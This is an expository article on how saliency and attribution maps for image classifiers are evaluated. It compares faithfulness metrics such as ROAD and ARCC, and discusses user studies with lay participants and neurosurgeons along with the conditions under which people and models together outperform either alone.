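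Reliability is necessary for a useful ranking but doesn't make it correct, as Fresz and colleagues stress. A metric that measured only how much of the picture a map covers could rank explainers identically on every image and still provide no information about the model. Low reliability doesn't always mean the metric is flawed, because one explainer may be better on pictures with small objects and another on pictures with large ones.

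#### Choosing a metric with synthetic images

*How to Evaluate and Refine your CAM* tests the metrics on images with an intended answer. It applies ten explainers to four networks trained on its pictures of small shapes over crowded backgrounds. For each metric, it correlates the metric's score with the map's similarity to the shape's mask. It then repeats the comparison on the cartoon birds, using the score that Hesse and colleagues derive from removing body parts.

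The widely used metric Average Drop came last in both comparisons. It multiplies the image by the map, which darkens the areas the map marks as unimportant, and records how much the class probability falls. A map that marks everything leaves the image intact and gets a perfect score. ADCC, an existing combination of metrics, is meant to prevent this by also rewarding small maps, but a trivial map can still score well. The paper's example has a value of 0.5 everywhere except at two pixels. Multiplying by it dims the whole picture almost evenly, which hardly affects the classifier, and the map still counts as only half full. Both Average Drop and ADCC rated this map about as highly as real explanations, while ROAD gave it a low score.

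The paper's own metric, ARCC, combines ROAD with two other quantities:

$$\mathrm{ARCC}=\frac{3}{\dfrac{1}{\text{coherency}}+\dfrac{1}{1-\text{complexity}}+\dfrac{1}{\text{ROAD}}}$$

Coherency is high if explaining the masked image gives a map similar to the first one. Complexity is the average value of the map, so a map that marks less has lower complexity. The formula combines its parts with a harmonic mean, which stays low if any one part is low. For example, parts of 0.9, 0.9 and 0.1 give about 0.25, although their ordinary average is 0.63.

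ARCC had the highest correlation with the shape masks, but on the birds it did no better than ROAD alone. The shape masks are small by design, so a metric that rewards small maps has an advantage there even if it isn't better at detecting faithfulness. The bird scores are based on how the model responds to missing parts. They give good reason to choose ROAD over Average Drop, but not to choose ARCC over ROAD.

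### Why no map can meet every requirement

Some disagreement between explainers would remain even if researchers had a perfect metric. Sarpong and Commey summarize a theorem by Bilodeau and colleagues (2024) as showing that no attribution method can satisfy all of a small set of reasonable requirements. They conclude that choosing a method means choosing which requirements to keep. The theorem doesn't imply that every map is wrong.

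A model with one feature shows how two sensible requirements can conflict. The first is completeness, which means that the importances add up to the difference between the model's output for the input and its output for a neutral baseline. The second is that a positive importance should mean that a little more of the feature raises the output. Consider two models with a baseline of 0 and an input of 1:

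$$f(x)=x,\qquad g(x)=3x-2x^2$$

Both $f$ and $g$ output 0 at the baseline and 1 at the input. Since there is only one feature, any complete method, such as Integrated Gradients, must give it an importance of 1 in both models. But increasing the input to 1.1 raises $f$ to 1.1 and lowers $g$ to 0.88. The importance of 1 correctly accounts for the total change from the baseline, but for $g$ it is a wrong guide to the effect of a small increase in the input.

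The gradient gets the second question right, since it is 1 for $f$ and −1 for $g$. It fails completeness, because −1 isn't the total change in $g$. Someone who needs the effect of one particular change can avoid the conflict by making that change and rerunning the model. For the bat classifier, that means covering the hitter and reading the new score.

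## Does the explanation help a person do something?

A map can be faithful without helping the person who looks at it. Utility is how much an explanation helps someone with a stated purpose, and it depends on the purpose as much as on the map. An engineer can learn from the true map of the bat classifier that the classifier will do badly on bats in a shop window. The same map may not help someone who only wants to know whether the classifier labeled one photograph correctly.

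An explanation map may be meant to help a person catch wrong predictions, find shortcuts the model uses, or predict what the model will do with new images. Researchers can test each purpose by showing the map to some people but not others and comparing how well the two groups do. Jin and colleagues regard such experiments as the gold standard, although the experiments are slow and expensive and can cover only a few explainers.

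### Is this label right?

Nguyen, Kim and Nguyen (2021), in *The effectiveness of feature attribution methods*, asked 320 people without special training to judge whether a classifier had labelled photographs correctly. Each person saw a photograph, the classifier's most probable label and its confidence in that label. One group saw nothing else, three groups also saw a heatmap, and a fifth also saw the three training images of the predicted class that were most similar to the photograph in the classifier's last convolutional layer.

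Two of the heatmaps explained the classifier. One came from Grad-CAM and the other from Extremal Perturbation, which searches for the small part of the image that best preserves the class score. The third heatmap was a control from a salient-object detector, a separate network that marks whatever stands out in a picture without using any information about the classifier.

About half of the participants judged everyday ImageNet photographs, and the rest judged photographs of 120 dog breeds. Each person answered five practice questions and then 40 more, including ten easy ones that the researchers used to exclude careless participants. For each collection, the researchers chose 150 photographs that the classifier had labeled correctly, 150 that it had labeled wrongly, and 150 adversarial images, which contain small, deliberate changes that make the classifier fail. The table shows the average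 percentage of correct judgments.

| Shown in addition to the label and confidence | ImageNet | Dog breeds |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 72.44 | 61.71 |
| Grad-CAM map | 72.58 | 60.56 |
| Extremal Perturbation map | 73.85 | 56.67 |
| Salient-object map | 72.06 | 61.67 |
| Three similar training images | 76.08 | 57.20 |

On ImageNet, people with Grad-CAM maps did half a point better than people with maps that had no connection to the classifier. The differences among the three heatmaps were not statistically significant. With about 32 people per group, the margin of error on a difference between two groups is roughly 4 points, so the study could have missed a small benefit from Grad-CAM.

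The mix of images also affects the comparison. Two thirds of the labels were wrong, so a person who rejected every label would have been right about 67% of the time. Nguyen and colleagues found that people with the salient-object map rejected more labels than the others, which would have raised their score in this test. All five groups in the dog experiment scored below 67%.

To estimate how people would do in ordinary use, the researchers left out the adversarial images and weighted the rest by how often each kind occurs in the original collections. They compared people's accuracy with that of an automatic rule that accepts a label whenever the classifier's confidence exceeds a fixed threshold. On ImageNet, the rule was right 80.79% of the time, and people who saw only the label and confidence were right 84.79% of the time. Heatmaps raised people's accuracy to as much as 88.77%. People using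 any of the three kinds of heatmap, including the salient-object map, beat the rule by about 6 to 8 percentage points. Some of the benefit may therefore come from directing attention to the main object, which doesn't require an explanation of the classifier.

On ordinary dog photographs, the automatic rule scored 81.14%. People shown heatmaps or confidence alone did worse, and only the group shown similar training images did better, at 82.88%. Yet this group had one of the lowest scores when the test included adversarial images and many more classifier errors. Nguyen and colleagues report that explanations, apart from the salient-object map, tended to make people accept more labels. That helps when most labels are right and hurts when most are wrong, so an explanation's measured usefulness can change with the model's error rate even if people respond to it the same way.

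The training images seem to have helped on ImageNet because people could compare them with the photograph being classified. In one case, the classifier labeled a bird, a bee eater, as a lorikeet. The similar training images showed that lorikeets have a blue and orange pattern, which the bird in the photograph lacked. The heatmap only marked the bird. Such comparisons are harder with dogs, because a person who doesn't know the breeds may be unable to tell a Bernese mountain dog from a Gordon setter even with examples of one of them.

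Eleven machine learning researchers took the ImageNet test too. The five who used Grad-CAM were right 68.00% of the time, and the six who used similar training images were right 76.67% of the time. The groups are too small to estimate the difference reliably, but the results don't suggest that expertise made Grad-CAM more helpful.

### Do people do better with maps that score well on localization?

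Nguyen and colleagues also checked whether localization scores predict how much a map helps. For the 150 correctly labeled photographs from each collection, they correlated each map's localization score with the share of people who judged that photograph correctly.

For Grad-CAM on ImageNet, the correlation with people's accuracy was 0.22 for IoU, 0.21 for the pointing game and 0.15 for whether a box drawn from the map matched the annotation. For Grad-CAM on dogs and for Extremal Perturbation on both collections, every correlation was between −0.12 and 0.07. A correlation of 0.22 means IoU accounts for only about 5% of the variation in people's accuracy. People often judged a label correctly even when the map barely overlapped the object.

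Some of this weakness could be noise. Only a few people saw each combination of photograph and map, so the measured accuracy for any one photograph is unreliable. If half of its variation were chance, a true correlation of 0.31 would appear as

$$0.31\times\sqrt{0.5}\approx 0.22$$

Noise of this kind can't explain why most of the correlations were close to zero, unless the true correlations were also small.

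A more serious limitation is that the analysis included only photographs whose labels were correct, so "accuracy" was the share of people who accepted the label. Even a strong correlation would have shown only that people accept correct labels more readily when the map marks the object. To show that a localization score predicts utility, the researchers would also need evidence that people reject wrong labels more often when the maps score higher. Overlap with an annotation of the true object may not be a suitable score for those cases. If a classifier calls a bee eater a lorikeet, a map that marks the bird overlaps the annotation perfectly and makes the wrong label look reasonable.

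Before the main experiment, Nguyen and colleagues tried plain gradients and Integrated Gradients on a few people and dropped both because the maps were too noisy to be useful. Yet Integrated Gradients was among the more accurate explainers in the CLEVR-XAI and SMERF tests. A map may therefore do well in a controlled test of faithfulness and still be too noisy for people to use.

### Neurosurgeons and a second opinion

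In *Evaluating the Clinical Utility of Artificial Intelligence Assistance and its Explanation*, Jin, Fatehi and colleagues (2024) tested a faithful explainer with 35 neurosurgeons, 21 of them still in training. Each doctor was asked to read 25 MRI scans of gliomas, a type of brain tumor, and decide whether each tumor was a glioblastoma, the highest grade, or a grade II or III glioma. Twenty-nine of the doctors finished all the scans.

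The model was right on 22 of the 25 scans. The researchers explained its answers with SmoothGrad, which they had chosen from 16 explainers because it was the most faithful to this model in their tests. The doctors gave their answer in three stages:

1. They read the scan and gave their own answer.
2. They saw the model's prediction and could change their answer.
3. They saw the attribution map, could change their answer again, and rated from 0 to 10 how closely the marked area matched their clinical judgment.

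| | Average accuracy |
|---|---|
| Doctors alone | 82.5% |
| Doctors with the prediction | 87.7% |
| Doctors with the prediction and the map | 88.5% |
| Model alone | 88.0% |

The prediction significantly improved the doctors' accuracy, but adding the map didn't significantly improve it further. An increase of 0.8 points over 25 scans is one extra correct answer for every five doctors. The researchers found that the doctors improved mainly by moving towards the model's answers, so their accuracy came close to the model's. They concluded that the maps gave no explicit reasons or descriptions of clinical features that could have helped doctors recognize the model's mistakes.

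The order of the stages may have reduced the map's effect, because the doctors had already answered twice before they saw it, the second time knowing the prediction. A study could avoid this by randomly assigning doctors to see either the prediction alone or the prediction with the map from the start. Still, the result shows that choosing a faithful explainer isn't enough to make its maps useful, even for experts.

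#### Did plausible maps persuade the doctors?

Jin and colleagues later used the ratings from this study to ask whether people are more likely to accept advice when its explanation is plausible. The average plausibility rating was 6.45 in the 649 decisions in which the doctor's final answer agreed with the model, and 3.82 in the 95 in which it didn't. The difference was statistically significant, and it remained after they adjusted for how easy each scan was.

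They interpret this as evidence that plausible explanations make doctors more likely to agree with the model. The ratings fit that interpretation, but a simpler one is that doctors who already agreed with the model may have rated the map higher for that reason. The question asked how well the map matched the doctor's own judgment, and most doctors probably had a firm judgment before they saw the map. Accuracy changed little after the map appeared, which makes the simpler interpretation more likely but doesn't rule out persuasion, since changes for the better and for the worse could have canceled out.

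Jin and colleagues also acknowledge that a doctor can agree with the model without having accepted its advice. With only two possible answers, the doctor may have reached the same one alone. They recommend that researchers in future studies ask participants directly whether they accepted the advice.

Four scans that Jin, Fatehi and colleagues present show why acceptance based on plausibility would be risky. The doctors gave the maps for two correct predictions average ratings of 7.27 and 3.13, and the maps for two wrong predictions 4.13 and 6.65. A doctor who accepted advice whenever the rating was above 5 would have been right about one scan of each kind. (The researchers question the recorded diagnosis for the scan rated 6.65, so the model may not have been wrong there.)

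### When can a person and a model do better than either alone?

Complementary performance means that a person and a model together are more accurate than either alone. Jin and colleagues prove two theorems about when this is possible. They assume that the person either accepts the model's answer or replaces it with their own independent answer, and that a more plausible explanation never makes acceptance less likely.

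According to the first theorem, complementary performance is impossible if plausibility is unrelated to whether the model is right. The second gives conditions under which it is possible. People must accept right advice more often than wrong advice, by a margin that depends on how accurate the person and the model are.

Suppose the model is right 80% of the time and the person 70% of the time, and their errors are independent. If the person accepts 80% of the advice regardless of whether it is right, the accuracy of the pair is

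$$0.8\times 0.8+0.2\times 0.7=0.78$$

This is better than the person alone but worse than the model alone. With this kind of acceptance, the result is always an average of the two accuracies, so it can't exceed the higher one.

Now suppose the person accepts 90% of the right advice and 40% of the wrong advice. The person still accepts 80% of all advice, but the pair does much better. Here are the expected results for 100 cases.

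| | Model right (80 cases) | Model wrong (20 cases) |
|---|---|---|
| Person accepts | 72, all correct | 8, all wrong |
| Person rejects | 8, of which 5.6 correct | 12, of which 8.4 correct |

Together, the person and the model get 86 answers right, more than either gets alone. By rejecting the model's advice, the person corrects 8.4 of its errors and changes 2.4 of its right answers to wrong ones.

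The same comparison gives a general condition. Let $a$ be the model's accuracy, $h$ the person's accuracy, $t$ the share of right advice that the person accepts and $f$ the share of wrong advice. If the errors are independent, the pair beats the model when it corrects more errors than it introduces:

$$h(1-a)(1-f)\;>\;(1-h)\,a\,(1-t)$$

In the example, the person must reject wrong advice at more than 1.7 times the rate at which they reject right advice. If the model were 95% accurate, the required ratio would be about 8. If the person and the model were equally accurate, any ratio above 1 would be enough. This agrees with simulations by Jin and colleagues, in which complementary performance became easier as the two accuracies got closer.

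Assuming independent errors is optimistic, because a blurred or unusual scan is often hard for both the person and the model. Suppose the person is still right 70% of the time overall, but only 40% of the time when the model is wrong. With the same acceptance rates, the pair would be right in 83% of cases instead of 86%.

#### What the first theorem leaves out

The first theorem also needs acceptance to be unrelated to whether the person would have been right. Suppose, for example, that a doctor knows one type of tumor extremely well and finds every map of it unconvincing, whether or not the model is right. She rejects 20 of 100 predictions, all for tumors of this type, and her own answer is right every time. She accepts the other 80. If the model is right 80% of the time in both groups, the total is

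$$64+20=84$$

The doctor and the model together are more accurate than the model alone, although she accepted right and wrong advice equally often. Without the model, she could still have been 70% accurate, if she would have been right on 50 of the other 80 scans. She gained by knowing when to rely on her own judgment, and the maps did not help her tell good advice from bad.

The same dependence can also do harm. If she had rejected the model's advice only in 20 cases where her own answer was wrong, the total would have been 64. The theorem holds when acceptance is unrelated to whether the model or the person is correct, but real people's plausibility ratings could easily be related to what they know.

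### Rewarding plausibility only when the model is right

Jin and colleagues propose to keep measuring plausibility but to change what counts as a good result. Instead of choosing the explainer with the most plausible maps on average, a researcher would choose the one whose plausibility best tracks something the user wants to know. They write the utility of an explainer as a correlation. With $P$ for plausibility and $G$ for the thing the user wants to know, it is

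$$U=\mathrm{Corr}(P,G)$$

For checking predictions, $G$ can be the probability the model gave to the correct label. An explainer that always marks the tumor would score zero or have no defined score, because its plausibility never changes. An explainer that marks the tumor when the model is right and something else when the model is wrong would score highly. The score therefore addresses misleading explanations, which can become more common when researchers choose explainers for their average plausibility.

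Jin and colleagues found correlations of about 0.3 to 0.4 on this metric for 16 explainers on brain scans. They consider these values low to moderate and say they cast doubt on how useful the explainers are for checking predictions. The worked case suggests that explainers with such correlations might still be useful. Suppose every map is either plausible or not, 80% of predictions have a plausible map, and the person accepts only those predictions. If the correlation between plausibility and correctness is 0.35, the person accepts 87% of right advice and 52% of wrong advice, and the pair is right 83.6% of the time. With any correlation above 0.125, the pair would be right more often than the model alone.

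Real users are unlikely to gain that much. The group calculated plausibility from a tumor mask, which may not match a doctor's impression of the map. Doctors also don't accept advice by a fixed rule, and hard scans can mislead both the doctor and the model. The map also has to offer more than the model's confidence does. In the ImageNet study, people who saw only the label and the confidence achieved about half of the improvement over the automatic rule. Researchers who report $U$ for an explainer could calculate the same correlation for the model's confidence, which takes no extra work to display.

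A map can also be useful for one purpose and harmful for another. When the horse classifier correctly recognizes a horse by its caption, a faithful map marks the caption. This looks implausible to someone checking the prediction, who may then reject a right answer, but it shows someone looking for shortcuts what is wrong with the classifier. The explainer's utility score would be lower for the first task and could be higher for the second, so a researcher has to choose the purpose before calculating $U$.

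### Finding a shortcut nobody knows about

Finding a shortcut is easier for someone who already suspects it. If an engineer thinks a horse classifier might use captions, a map that highlights a caption will confirm the suspicion. An engineer who doesn't suspect this has to notice the odd map, recognize that it shows a general pattern rather than a single mistake, and work out which feature the classifier uses.

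Adebayo, Muelly and colleagues (2022) measured these abilities separately in *Post hoc explanations may be ineffective for detecting unknown spurious correlation*. As Jin and colleagues describe it, they measured how well an explanation reveals a known shortcut, whether it gives cause for concern when the shortcut is unknown, and how often it raises a false alarm. The cause-for-concern measure checks whether maps become less plausible when the model has learned a shortcut. Across five image classification tasks, three types of explanation, including attribution maps, were reliable only some of the time.

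False alarms matter because most suspicious maps may come from sound classifiers. Suppose one classifier in ten relies on a shortcut, and an explainer produces suspicious maps for 60% of those and 20% of the others. Among 100 classifiers, 6 with shortcuts and 18 without would get suspicious maps, so only a quarter of the warnings would be justified. The engineer would still need to test each flagged classifier, for example by removing the caption and running the classifier again.

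Jin and colleagues also report a study by Sun and colleagues (2023) of classifiers for detecting an enlarged heart in chest X-rays. Only two of the six explainers tested were highly sensitive to a known shortcut. Finding an unknown shortcut would be harder, because the researchers would not know where to look.

Some shortcuts, such as the early AI-image detector's reliance on file formats, aren't located anywhere in the image, so a map can't mark them. A user needs an experiment on the data or a different form of explanation to find them.

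### Predicting what the model will do

An explanation of one prediction can also help a person understand the model more generally. To test this, a researcher can show people some images with the model's answers and maps, then ask them to predict its answers for new images without maps. A comparison group sees the same images and answers but no maps. If the maps help, the people who saw them should make better predictions.

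The choice of new images affects whether a test can show which map is more useful. For the bat classifier, the true map and the bat-only map lead to opposite predictions about a bat on a shelf. On ordinary pictures of a hitter holding a bat, people with either map would predict a high score.

The same problem affects tests with real classifiers. If a model is 90% accurate, a person who names the object in each picture will predict the model's answer 90% of the time without understanding the model. The test therefore needs enough images on which the model is wrong or on which different explanations lead to different predictions. Shen and Huang (2020), whose study Nguyen and colleagues discuss, dealt with this by asking people to identify the wrong label that a model had given, which is never the correct name of the object.

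A researcher also has to distinguish what people learn from the map from what they learn from the model's answers. People who see the model label ten captioned horse pictures "horse", and then a captioned car "horse" too, might discover the shortcut without a map. The comparison group shows whether this happens because it has the same chance to learn from the answers.

Asking people to predict the model's output is a closer test of faithfulness than asking them to judge whether its labels are correct, because the right answer depends on the model and not on the object in the picture. But the result still depends on the people as well as the map. A faithful map may fail because it is hard to read, and an unfaithful one may succeed if its errors don't affect the predictions the researcher asks for.

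### Can a useful explanation be unfaithful?

Maps can score well on the proposed utility metric, $U$, without showing what the model used. Suppose an engineer secretly runs a second, more accurate classifier and makes maps that highlight the object when the two classifiers agree and a patch of background when they disagree. The maps would be plausible mainly when the first classifier was right, so $U$ would be high and people could use the maps to catch errors. But the maps would contain no information about which parts of the image the first classifier had used.

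These maps could help someone who only needs to accept or reject predictions, but a plain warning that the two classifiers disagree would be equally useful and more honest. An engineer trying to repair the first classifier would be worse off with the maps, because they might see the patch of background and collect new photographs with different backgrounds, when the classifier had been relying on a caption.

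*A Theoretical Framework for AI Models Explainability with Application in Biomedicine* (2022) warns that a plausible but unfaithful explanation can deceive people into thinking a model follows a rationale that it doesn't. *Aligning Faithful Interpretations with their Social Attribution* (2020) adds that people ask for an explanation to understand the decision process, not to be persuaded that the decision is right. A map that leads to good decisions for the wrong reason may serve them poorly.

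Jin and colleagues answer the objection by making faithfulness a separate requirement. An explanation should first reflect the model's decision process, and its plausibility should then indicate the quality of the decision. They also want researchers to test any further purpose claimed for the explanation, such as finding biases. The secret second classifier would fail the faithfulness requirement however useful its maps were.

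These requirements can conflict for a single model. If a classifier uses the same part of the tumor whether its answer is right or wrong, a faithful map will look equally plausible in both cases, so its utility for catching errors will be low. An explainer could raise $U$ for that classifier only by adding information from elsewhere or by misreporting what the classifier used. A separate uncertainty estimate, shown beside the map, could warn the user of a likely error without changing the explanation.
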